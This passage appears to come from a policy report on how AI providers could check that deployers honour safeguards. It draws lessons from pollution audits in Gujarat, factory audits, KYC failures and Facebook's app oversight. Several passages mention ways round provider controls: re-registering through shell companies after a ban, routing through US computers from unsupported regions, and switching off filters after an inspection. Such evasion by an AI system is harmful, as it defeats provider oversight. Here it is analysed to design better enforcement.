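Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, explain why these rules had so little effect. Plants could shop around for a favourable report, so auditors gained customers by being lenient. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their sample, cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them only as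 a formality.

### Random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others had new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
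2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. A repeat measurement of this kind is called a *back-check*.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

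Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had no reason to expect a check. These auditors reported 7% of readings for dust from boiler chimneys as above the legal limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it.

The auditors' figures also clustered in a suspicious way. The table counts a reading as "just below the limit" if it was between 75% and 100% of the limit:

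| | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Unlike the auditors' readings, the back-checks did not cluster below the limit. They would have if plants had been controlling their pollution just well enough to pass, so Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made up numbers. The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, apparently because inventing a narrow pass was cheaper than measuring a very clean plant. Some clean plants therefore got no credit for their low pollution.

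A provider could look for the same pattern in audit reports on deployers without visiting anyone. Suppose it required filters to stop 95% of a set of harmful prompts, and most reports gave figures between 95% and 96%. A few back-checks would show whether the auditors were inventing results or the deployers were adjusting their filters until they barely passed.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

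### Why pollution fell only at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good evidence that those readings were real.

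The share of readings within the legal limit was 57% under the old system and about 60% under the new rules, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The dirtiest plants had cut their pollution but were still above the limit, while plants slightly above it had done little.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Accurate audits changed plants' behaviour where a serious penalty was likely, which is consistent with the deterrence condition. An AI provider that receives accurate reports of missing human review but never suspends anyone should expect little improvement.

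The experiment can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The evidence about individual rules is weaker. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent back-check there.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, and plants could go on choosing lenient auditors if auditors were not assigned at random. If a provider copied only the cheapest part, such as a list of approved auditors for deployers to choose from, the result would be close to Gujarat's old system, in which auditors also needed certification.

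The new rules also did nothing about plants that filed no report. Each year, 26% to 36% of the plants in each group didn't file one, with no significant difference between the groups. Some of these plants had closed or didn't think the rules applied to them, but the researchers also found signs that especially dirty plants avoided filing under the old system. A provider would need to treat a missing report as a failed audit, much as US government auditors do with missing documents.

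The researchers estimate that the new system costs about $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, but they call these figures far from definitive. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, reports that the regulator approved random allocation, fixed fees and rechecking in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment for the 2015 reform. We know less about how well the reform has worked over time, because Duflo and colleagues studied only two years. They warned that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

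### Extra inspections chosen at random

While this experiment was running, the researchers tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution. They doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and chose the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

The extra visits found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose. On its own, the regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator had poor information about plants, so better monitoring would have helped it further.

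This is a reason to use risk-based sampling if the aim is to stop violations rather than estimate how common they are. A provider that only doubled its random checks might see little improvement. But targeting requires some reason to suspect particular companies. Gujarat's regulator could use its past inspections, while a provider may have only usage records, which are little help in finding companies that skip human review.

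Random back-checks seem to have worked better than random inspections because they put pressure on auditors rather than plants. The first experiment involved 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, far fewer than the 473 plants. Suppose an auditor invents the results for ten plants, and each report has a 20% chance of a back-check. The chance that at least one invented report gets checked is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, compared with 20% for a single plant. An auditor caught lying can also lose work at many plants, so the possible penalty is larger.

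### What changes the number of violations auditors record

Clothing and electronics brands use private auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow rules on matters such as child labour, pay and fire safety. Like AI providers, these brands set conditions for companies whose daily work they can't see. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

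The researchers compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as size, couldn't explain the results. They also took account of the year and of how many times the factory had been audited before. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations, and the number varied with who did the audit and who paid:

| Feature of the audit | Change in recorded violations |
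|---|---|
| An auditor on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with an all-male team | about 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with an all-male team | 7% more |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member | 0.14 more violations |

More experienced teams also recorded more violations, though each extra year of experience added less than the one before. Having a graduate degree on the team made no clear difference. The training that helped seems to have been specific, such as learning to spot falsified payroll records. For AI audits, this suggests that practice in finding fake review logs may help an auditor more than a general qualification.

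Short and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences between teams. Returning auditors may look again for the problems they found last time, or grow friendly with the managers. Women may get more information from factory workers, who are often women themselves. The data can't confirm these explanations. The auditing company said it assigned staff mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that the differences arose because some teams got worse factories.

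These effects are small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat. The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid for its audit had less opportunity to shop for a lenient auditor. This may partly explain the difference. If so, letting deployers choose their auditors may do more damage than letting them pay.

But this study had no back-checks, so it can't show how many violations all the teams missed. If brand-paid audits found only half of a factory's violations and factory-paid audits found 8% fewer than that, the difference between them would be minor compared with the number that even brand-paid audits missed. Surprise visits recorded about 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

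A second study of social audits by Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) looked at whether working conditions improved. Suppliers improved more when their auditors were highly trained and when the monitoring programme was cooperative, and most when both were true. They also improved more when the risk of public exposure was greater. The finding about cooperation is a reason not to use every audit to look for accounts to close, especially with small deployers that may not have understood the rules.

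### A certificate three weeks before a fire

On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some workers, and Short and colleagues call both clear violations of the standard.

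It is hard to know what went wrong in the audit. Managers could have unlocked the exits for the auditors and relocked them afterwards, but barred windows would have been harder to hide. In *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (2012), Zaheer wrote that SA8000 certification follows an audit of a company's policies, procedures and documentation. An auditor who concentrated on documents might have read a good fire-safety policy without checking the exits.

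The audit report might settle the question, but RINA has not published it. The company said in a reply carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2018) that it couldn't release documents for legal reasons. It also said it had reviewed the case with SAAS, the organisation that accredits SA8000 auditors, and that SAAS had then significantly revised the standard, particularly on fire safety. SAAS was responsible for supervising the auditors, but this hadn't prevented the factory from getting its certificate.

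In 2018, eight human rights, labour and consumer organisations filed a complaint against the auditor RINA with an Italian government office that handles complaints about multinational companies. One of the organisations, ECCHR, argued in *OECD complaint against Italian auditor RINA* (2018) that RINA could have prevented hundreds of deaths by doing its job properly. RINA defended its actions, according to Just Style's *Auditing firm RINA defends actions over fatal Ali Enterprises fire* (2018).

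According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, RINA took part in months of mediation but refused to sign the resulting agreement, which would have led to payments to the victims' families and required RINA to improve its audits. Clean Clothes Campaign also wants companies and auditors to publish all reports on working conditions, which would let workers compare the reports with what they see every day. Users of an AI product could similarly check what a report says about a chatbot's AI notice, but not what it says about human review.

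The fire shows that a building can have a recent certificate from an accredited auditor and still have dangers that anyone would find when trying to leave. A single case can't show how often certificates are wrong.

### The binding agreement after Rana Plaza

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing 1,100 factory workers. Journalists and campaigners focused mostly on the global retailers whose suppliers used the building. Many of these retailers then joined the Bangladesh Accord, a legally binding agreement to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on fire safety and structural repairs at their suppliers' factories.

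Unlike a certificate scheme, the Accord used inspectors who were independent of the factories, and it published their findings. A factory that buys a certificate can keep the auditor's report private, and its customers haven't promised to pay for repairs. The more retailers signed the Accord, the harder it was for a factory to avoid repairs by finding a customer that hadn't.

An equivalent for AI would be an agreement among several providers to pay for independent inspections of high-risk products, publish the results and suspend deployers that didn't fix the problems. Compliance would be harder to verify than in a factory building, because an inspector can photograph a new fire door and it usually stays where it is, while a deployer can switch off a filter the day after an inspection or move its reviewers to other work. Providers might also feel less pressure to sign. The retailers signed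 under intense public pressure after more than a thousand deaths, whereas a hiring tool that rejects people without review harms them one at a time and mostly out of sight.

### Certificates and reports for AI deployers

A deployer can show several kinds of document to reassure a provider or a customer. The cheapest is a signed self-certification, which has an obvious weakness because nobody outside the company checks it unless the provider decides to. An audit report looks much more reliable, but audit reports in Gujarat were often unreliable.

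Business customers often ask for a *SOC 2 report*, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over its systems and data. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers how they worked over several months. Every report covers security, and the company can add other subjects, such as privacy. The hiring-software firm could earn a clean report for protecting applicants' CVs even if no recruiter ever read them.

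*ISO/IEC 42001* is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. To get a certificate, a company must show an outside certifier that it has suitable policies, assesses its risks, assigns responsibilities and corrects problems. These requirements are closer to what AI providers care about, since a company's policies may include human review. But the certificate covers the company's management system, not the safeguards in each product, so it doesn't show what share of recommendations someone reviewed or how many mistakes the reviewers caught.

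The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry organisation, published *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) for auditing AI controls at companies that use AI services, including those that build them into their own apps. It is more specific about filters than the other documents. An auditor should evaluate how the company checks inputs in practice and whether its checks on outputs suit the product's risks. The auditor should also confirm that the company regularly attacks its own filters in tests, fixes the weaknesses it finds and measures how well the filters work. However, the instructions for filters set no minimum share of harmful text that a filter must stop.

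Under the guidelines, customers should "conduct or commission" an independent audit of their AI use at least once a year. The people who manage the AI systems must not control the audit. This protects the auditor from the product team, but the company still arranges the audit and has an interest in the result.

| Document | Who picks and pays the auditor | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | No auditor | Nobody, unless the provider samples declarations |
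| SOC 2 report | The deployer | Other accountants periodically review some of the firm's files |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The deployer | An accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited |
| Audit under the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | The deployer conducts or commissions it | A board committee or similar body oversees the audit |

None of these checks on auditors is a back-check like those in Gujarat. Reviewing an accountant's files can reveal sloppy work, but a carefully invented test result may look fine on paper. Accreditation bodies may watch certifiers at work, but certifiers who know they are being watched have a strong reason to be thorough that day.

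Large shops that accept payment cards also hire their own security assessors, and in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired the auditor directly. AI audits aren't necessarily as inaccurate as Gujarat's were. Large accounting firms have reputations to protect, and the researchers accept that this can improve audits in markets with a few big firms. But they add that recent US history suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight by a regulator.

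One auditor may also rely on another's report. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), written for audits of companies that develop models, tells auditors to obtain any existing SOC 2 Type II and ISO 42001 reports, confirm that those audits covered the relevant systems, and check whether the company fixed past problems. These precautions are sensible, but an auditor who accepts a false test result from an earlier report endorses it without adding evidence.

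A provider that receives an audit report from a deployer should first check whether it covers the relevant product and safeguard, and whether the auditor tested the safeguard or only read about it. It should also ask how the auditor chose the cases and whether the deployer can stop the auditor from showing the results to the provider. If the deployer can keep bad reports private, it can hire another auditor and send in only the report it likes.

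### Back-checks for AI audits

An AI provider could copy the Gujarat system fairly closely. Suppose 500 high-risk deployers each pay a fixed fee into a central fund and are randomly assigned to ten audit firms, 50 to each firm. Other experts then repeat ten of each firm's audits. If a firm hides violations at 29% of its deployers, there is about a 97% chance that the repeated audits include at least one of those deployers. Even if the experts recognise only 60% of the hidden violations they encounter, they have about an 85% chance of finding one.

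If an audit costs $10,000 and a back-check costs the same, repeating a fifth of the audits adds $2,000 per deployer. The provider could reduce this cost by repeating only the parts of an audit that are easiest to falsify.

How well back-checking works depends on the safeguard. To back-check a filter, the second expert can send the same harmful prompts as the auditor, along with some new ones in case the deployer has blocked only the originals. Back-checking an AI notice takes a few minutes. For human review, she can take the same sample of decisions and have different specialists judge them. The auditor should keep a copy of each file from the first visit, so that the second expert can tell whether the deployer has since added missing notes.

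Some of an honest auditor's results will differ from the back-checks. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, and a deployer may update its product between the audit and the back-check. Gujarat's pollution also varied from day to day, so the researchers based auditors' pay on their average difference from the back-checks across several pollutants. An AI scheme could base pay on the average difference across many prompts and products. An auditor whose reports are consistently more favourable than the back-checks is careless or dishonest, and the fund can stop assigning it work in either case.

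Who should run the fund is less clear. A provider has the authority to require audits, but it loses revenue each time it suspends a customer. Deployers might also switch to a competing provider that demands only a signed declaration, whereas plants in Gujarat couldn't escape the new rules by choosing another regulator. A government agency or a group of large providers could make it harder to avoid audits this way, but neither would reach deployers that run open-weight models on their own servers unless the law required those deployers to take part.

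## Identity checks on customers

A provider has to know who its deployers are and what they sell before it can assign auditors to them. Banks collect similar information about their clients through *know-your-customer* (KYC) checks, and some AI providers now run similar checks on customers who want access to sensitive capabilities. Experiments and court cases show that KYC checks often fail in finance, even though they are much older there and the penalties are much larger.

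### How KYC works in banking

Suppose a small import company applies for a bank account. The bank should do four things:

1. It identifies the company from its registration documents. It also identifies the *beneficial owner*, the person who really controls the company, usually from a passport.
2. It rates the risk that the company will launder money. A company that works on government contracts in a country with widespread corruption should get a higher rating, and more questions, than a local bakery.
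3. It monitors the account for activity that doesn't fit the customer's business, such as a bakery that suddenly receives $2 million from abroad.
4. It reports suspicious transactions to the authorities. US banks must also report large cash transactions, whether or not they look suspicious.

The first two steps mostly happen before the customer can use the account, and the other two continue while it is open. An AI provider could ask for a company's name and planned product at sign-up, then use telemetry to check whether the company's requests fit that description.

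### Global Shell Games

A *shell company* has a legal identity but no real business. Most shell companies are legal, but criminals can use one to hide money if nobody can trace the company to its owner. International rules therefore require that authorities can identify the beneficial owner. In practice, this depends on the firms that set up and sell the companies, because few government registries recorded beneficial owners when researchers first tested the rules.

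In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients asked for identification. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company confidentially and usually asked which identity documents the firm required.

In the basic version of the email, the sender was a consultant from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark. In another version, the sender was a consultant on government procurement in a highly corrupt country. In a third, the sender worked for Muslim charities and came from a country that the researchers associated with terrorist financing. Other versions mentioned the rules or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the versions at random so that they could attribute differences in the replies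 to the emails rather than to the firms.

Of the replies, 48% didn't ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo ID. This includes the 22% that asked for no identity documents at all. The researchers also calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, to get an offer of a company without showing any ID:

| Location of the firms | Approaches needed |
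|---|---|
| Tax havens | 25.2 |
| Developing countries | 12 |
| Rich countries (OECD members) | 7.8 |

Rich countries did worst even though their governments had promoted the rules and criticised tax havens for secrecy. The cost of compliance can't explain this, because firms in poorer countries complied more often. Findley and colleagues blame an unwillingness to enforce the rules. Several countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect records. The United States didn't license them, and 41.5% of the US firms that replied required no documents.

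The firms also paid little attention to risk. The customer from a corrupt country needed about as many approaches to get an offer without ID as the one from a rich country (11.3 and 11.5), though the possible terrorist financier needed 18.5. Telling firms about the international rules made no clear difference, so ignorance of the rules was probably not the main problem. In the United States, mentioning that the tax authority enforced the rules reduced the share of emails that led to an offer without ID from 11.1% to 7.6%. If AI deployers react similarly, emailing them a reminder of a provider's usage policy would probably improve compliance little unless they also expect enforcement.

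More than three-quarters of the emails in the US sample got no reply, as did about half of those outside it. If firms had ignored these customers because they looked suspicious, the system would be working better than the replies suggest. To test this, the researchers sent a harmless question to the firms that had never answered. More than 90% ignored that too, so they probably hadn't ignored the earlier emails because the customers looked suspicious.

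The researchers didn't buy any companies, so the experiment recorded only what firms said they would require. Some firms might still have asked for a passport before completing a sale, and some that did ask for one might have accepted a forgery.

### Little improvement after ten years

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a second round from 2020 and 2021. In that round, 10% of emails led to an offer without ID, compared with 8.7% in the first round, and 5.6% got a response that met the full standard, down from 9.7%. The researchers are cautious about concluding that compliance got worse, because the pool of firms was different, but they found no sign that it had improved.

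Meanwhile, Britain and the EU had promoted public registries in which companies declare their beneficial owners. The researchers point out that these registries required no proof. Britain's listed a "Mr Jesus Christ" whose country of residence was "Heaven". An AI provider that asked deployers to describe their products but never checked the answers could also collect false entries, though most would be harder to spot.

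Banks did little better at distinguishing between customers. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) asked the world's internationally connected banks to open accounts for shell companies that posed different risks. The banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike. They also responded similarly regardless of how much money the researchers mentioned, which is hard to explain if banks were knowingly accepting risk for profit. One explanation the researchers consider is that banks simply follow routines.

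This is a reason to test AI providers' sign-up checks from outside. A tester could send each provider applications for a recipe app, a children's tutor and a hiring tool, and see whether the riskier products lead to more questions.

### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiring to launder money. The bank had a monitoring system, but according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024.

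The gaps existed because TD Bank had decided not to monitor most cheques and many other kinds of payment automatically. Its budget was not supposed to rise from year to year, a policy executives called a "flat cost paradigm", even though its profits and risks did rise. The bank added no new patterns for the monitoring software to look for from 2014 until late 2022, although its regulators and internal auditors repeatedly raised concerns.

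Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. The operators of one network gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep the network's transactions going. The bank also allowed more than $5 billion in transactions in accounts it had already decided to close.

Some of the bank's failures were in basic identification of customers. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office, describes a customer, Da Ying Sze, who brought cash into branches, often in bags. The bank failed to name him in more than 500 reports of large cash transactions, which together covered over $400 million.

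The Justice Department fined TD Bank $1.43 billion and made it forfeit $452 million, and FinCEN imposed a penalty of $1.3 billion. Two other regulators imposed penalties that counted towards these amounts, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). The bank must also accept independent monitors for several years, and PYMNTS's *Regulators Tell TD Bank How to Fix AML Failures* reports that a regulator restricted its growth.

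The fine was so large partly because the law allows up to $500,000 for each day that a bank lacks a working anti-money-laundering programme. Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank’s Guilty Plea* that prosecutors had never sought this maximum before. They applied it to every day from the start of 2014 to the end of October 2023, which comes to about $1.8 billion before a 20% reduction for partial cooperation.

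TD Bank's case shows what can happen when a company has to pay for checks that may drive customers away, though it is an extreme case and doesn't show how much other banks monitor. An AI provider could also collect every customer's details and then save money by monitoring less. Outsiders could detect this more easily if providers published the share of their traffic that they monitor for violations, broken down by type of customer.

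### What AI providers ask at sign-up

For a report in March 2026, the US PIRG Education Fund, the consumer group that tested AI toys, signed up as a developer with five providers. Landymore reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested only basic information, such as an email address and a credit card number. Anthropic asked how the testers planned to use its models and whether their product was for minors.

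PIRG then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that simulated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes. At least two of the three providers had asked no substantive questions about the product. OpenAI, Meta and xAI don't allow children under 13 to use their own chatbots, and Anthropic requires users of its chatbot to be adults, so a toymaker can give a child access to a model that the child isn't allowed to use through the provider's own chatbot.

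The test shows how easily a developer can get started, but not whether a provider would notice a toy with thousands of users. A 15-minute test of a simulated bear produces little activity for a monitoring system to detect. OpenAI told PIRG that it runs classifiers to protect minors and acts against developers who violate its policies.

Still, asking every developer whether their product is for children would take little effort. RJ Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, said that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who says they want to make a product for kids. A provider with this list could test the products instead of waiting for a consumer group to buy and test them. Anthropic's question is a start, but it protects children only if someone follows up on the answers.

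### Stricter checks for sensitive capabilities

Some providers ask for much more before they relax their own restrictions. Claude normally blocks some requests about computer security that could help either attackers or defenders. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, gives approved customers fewer such blocks at three levels:

- **Defense Access** is for work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks, and individuals can apply.
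- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses.
- **Specialized Access** is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applicants together with the US government.

Applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also provide their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a security-testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and says a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

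Approval normally covers only work on the customer's own systems. A customer that wants to sell services needs separate approval for each one, and a company officer has to sign off. In one permitted type of service, the customer's staff use Claude to do security work for a client, who receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Selling a service without approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

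These are some of the conditions, with the evidence that Anthropic requests and what it could check later:

| Condition | Evidence at application | Possible later check by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation exists | Name, address and registration number | Public business registers |
| At most 75 people have Red Team Access | Size of the team, for an in-house team | Its developer console counts them and turns off access above the limit |
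| Access keys for Defense Access expire within seven days (until December 15) | Self-certification | Its console keeps access off until the customer complies |
| Staff have passed background checks (Red Team and Specialized) | Self-certification | Only with the organisation's records |
| Staff review work before a client receives it | Description of the service and the officer's sign-off | Only with the organisation's records |

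Anthropic can enforce the rule on access keys without an inspector because its system controls whether a key works, but it has no such control over human review.

Anthropic monitors customers after it approves them. It requires data retention for this purpose, with some exceptions, and can narrow or withdraw access at any time. But the monitoring is meant to detect cyber misuse, and *Cyber Verification Program* doesn't describe any later check of whether staff review their work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on a new service in about one week, which leaves time to look at documents but probably not to visit the company.

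Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program was open by invitation only in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on their organisation's behalf. Their research must also fit the institution's mission. OpenAI's separate *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before it grants access.

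These programmes let trusted customers do things the provider would otherwise block. The hiring-software firm from the first section has no reason to apply, since Claude will rank job applicants without special permission. A provider that wanted verification to support its human-review rule would have to require it from ordinary deployers in high-risk areas.

### False names and new companies

Identity checks also help a provider keep out customers it has banned. Anthropic prohibits customers from automating account creation and from returning through another account after a ban. Without identity checks, though, it may not recognise a banned company that signs up again with a new email address and credit card.

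Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had found fraudulent accounts on a large scale. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a smaller case in which users hid their location and the purpose of their work. One user in an unsupported region reached Claude through computers in the United States, using an automatically generated account.

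A passport check would make it more expensive to open hundreds of accounts, but it might not stop a determined company from opening one more. Setting up a shell company can cost as little as a few hundred dollars and take a few hours. A toymaker banned by the provider could register a new company, get a genuine registration number, and apply under the new company's name with a different employee's passport.

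To catch this, the provider would need to know the customer's beneficial owner, as banks are supposed to. Anthropic's list of what organisations need for the Cyber Verification Program includes nothing about owners. A provider could also compare payment details and the deployer's standing instructions to the model with those of banned accounts. A children's toy that uses the same 800-word instructions as one banned last month probably comes from the same company or its supplier, even if the account is under a different name.

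### Identity is not evidence of a safeguard

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks can establish who a customer is, and they record what the customer says it will do, but they don't show whether the customer runs the safeguards its provider requires. A well-known hospital group can pass every identity check and still send patients medical advice that no doctor has read, while an anonymous developer may have an excellent filter.

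Identity checks can help verify one part of the human-review requirement, that reviewers hold any licence the law demands. A provider could ask a medical deployer for its reviewers' names and licence numbers and look them up in a public register. This would show that the deployer has named qualified people, but not that they do the reviews or even work for the company. The provider could then contact a few of them to ask.

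It could also compare the number of named reviewers with the number of recommendations in its telemetry, and request review logs if there are too few reviewers to have read every recommendation.

A customer's description of its product can be useful even if it is false. If a company registers a "document organiser" but instructs the model to reject job applicants, the provider can prove that the company misdescribed its product without knowing whether anyone reviews the rejections. The provider could make false registration a violation in itself, punishable by suspension. This rule would be much easier to enforce than a requirement for meaningful review.

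For filters and disclosure, registration mainly tells a tester where to look.

### Costs, exclusion and privacy

A large provider could afford a short review of every deployer. Spending 15 minutes on each of 100,000 deployers would take 25,000 hours, or about 13 people working for a year. At ten hours each, the reviews would take a million hours, or about 500 people for a year. So a provider could reasonably ask every deployer a few questions and reserve detailed checks for high-risk products.

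Identity checks may be hardest on people who can't produce the right documents. A small security-testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access only if its business registration is at least a year old and it has two certified testers, so a new start-up would have to wait. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company also considered an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to share its access. An honest developer may therefore be refused because of the country she works in.

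Costly identity checks would tempt AI providers to reject small developers. *Blame Game* discusses a similar problem in finance called "de-risking", in which banks cut off correspondent clients, the foreign banks that rely on them for international payments. These cuts led anti-money-laundering experts to ask whether there was too much regulation. If a check costs an AI provider $50 and a small developer brings in $20 of profit a year, rejecting the developer is cheaper than checking them. For ordinary low-risk products, the provider could avoid this by asking developers to describe their product without requiring a passport.

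Identity checks also create sensitive records. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification*, an outside company, Persona, collects and holds customers' IDs and selfies, and Anthropic's contracts limit the use of this data to verification and fraud prevention. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worried about how their data would be stored and what else it might be used for. These worries are reasonable, because replacing a passport after its image is stolen is much harder than changing a password.

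Checking companies is less intrusive than checking individuals because a company's registration number is usually already public. For sampling, the provider also needs the product's name, web address, audience and high-risk uses more than it needs an image of anyone's face.

### A list of products to sample from

A reliable list of deployers would let a provider draw the random samples that its estimates and audits depend on. The list should include each customer's products, because one company may use the same account for a harmless translation tool and a system that rejects insurance claims. Anthropic already approves each security service separately.

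The provider could share part of its customer list. Cross argues that the public has an interest in knowing which AI models people interact with. If testers could look up a talking toy's provider, they would know whose rules applied and where to send their evidence. Some deployers would object because competitors could see which model they use, but providers could answer testers' questions about one product at a time instead of publishing the whole list.

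The list would still be incomplete, but the provider can estimate how much is missing. It could have an investigator search advertisements and app stores and run covert tests, without consulting the list, to find 200 products that use its models. If 150 of those products are on the list, it covers about 75% of the products an outsider can find. Coverage is probably lower for software sold privately to insurers and employers, which the investigator is less likely to find.

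## Cases of suppliers told to police their customers

A provider that knows who its deployers are still has to find out whether they follow its conditions. Facebook had this problem with outside app developers, drug makers with doctors who prescribed a group of fentanyl medicines, and Microsoft with a military customer. Banks have it with the shops whose card payments they process.

### Facebook and the developers of outside apps

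Until about 2015, the developer of an app that connected to Facebook could often collect data about the friends of anyone who installed it. The US Department of Justice said in a 2019 complaint that friends who had never installed the app could prevent this only by finding a setting separate from the main privacy settings. Facebook's rules prohibited developers from selling the data, but Facebook couldn't see what developers did with it on their own computers.

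Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, built a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. Facebook later estimated that he had obtained data on up to 87 million people. He broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. After the Guardian reported this in December 2015, Facebook removed the app and asked Kogan and the firm to certify that they had deleted the data. Both certified this, and Facebook didn't inspect their computers. In March 2018 the New York Times and the Observer, helped by a former Cambridge Analytica employee, reported that copies still existed. The firm maintained that it had deleted the data.

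Facebook then reviewed apps that had once had access to large amounts of data. By September 2019 it had suspended tens of thousands of apps from about 400 developers. It suspended many of them only because their developers hadn't answered its questions, so the total doesn't show how many apps misused data. Suspending apps for not answering was sensible, since a developer with something to hide could otherwise have ignored the review.

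According to a Department of Justice filing, Facebook had already agreed, under a 2012 order, to run a privacy programme that addressed the risks of giving developers access to user data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had also accused it of misleading users about how it verified the security of outside apps. In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for violating the 2012 order. A new order requires chief executive Mark Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that the company complies with its privacy programme, and he can face civil or criminal penalties for a false certification (FTC 2019).

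The order also contains detailed instructions for checking developers, which the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* lists. Facebook must:

1. require each developer to self-certify every year that it follows the platform's terms, and to state its purpose for each type of data;
2. cut off a developer that fails to certify and doesn't correct this within 30 days;
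3. monitor developers through manual reviews and automated scans, with an audit, assessment or technical test at least once a year;
4. base penalties solely on the violation's severity, nature and impact, the developer's malice or past violations, and the law.

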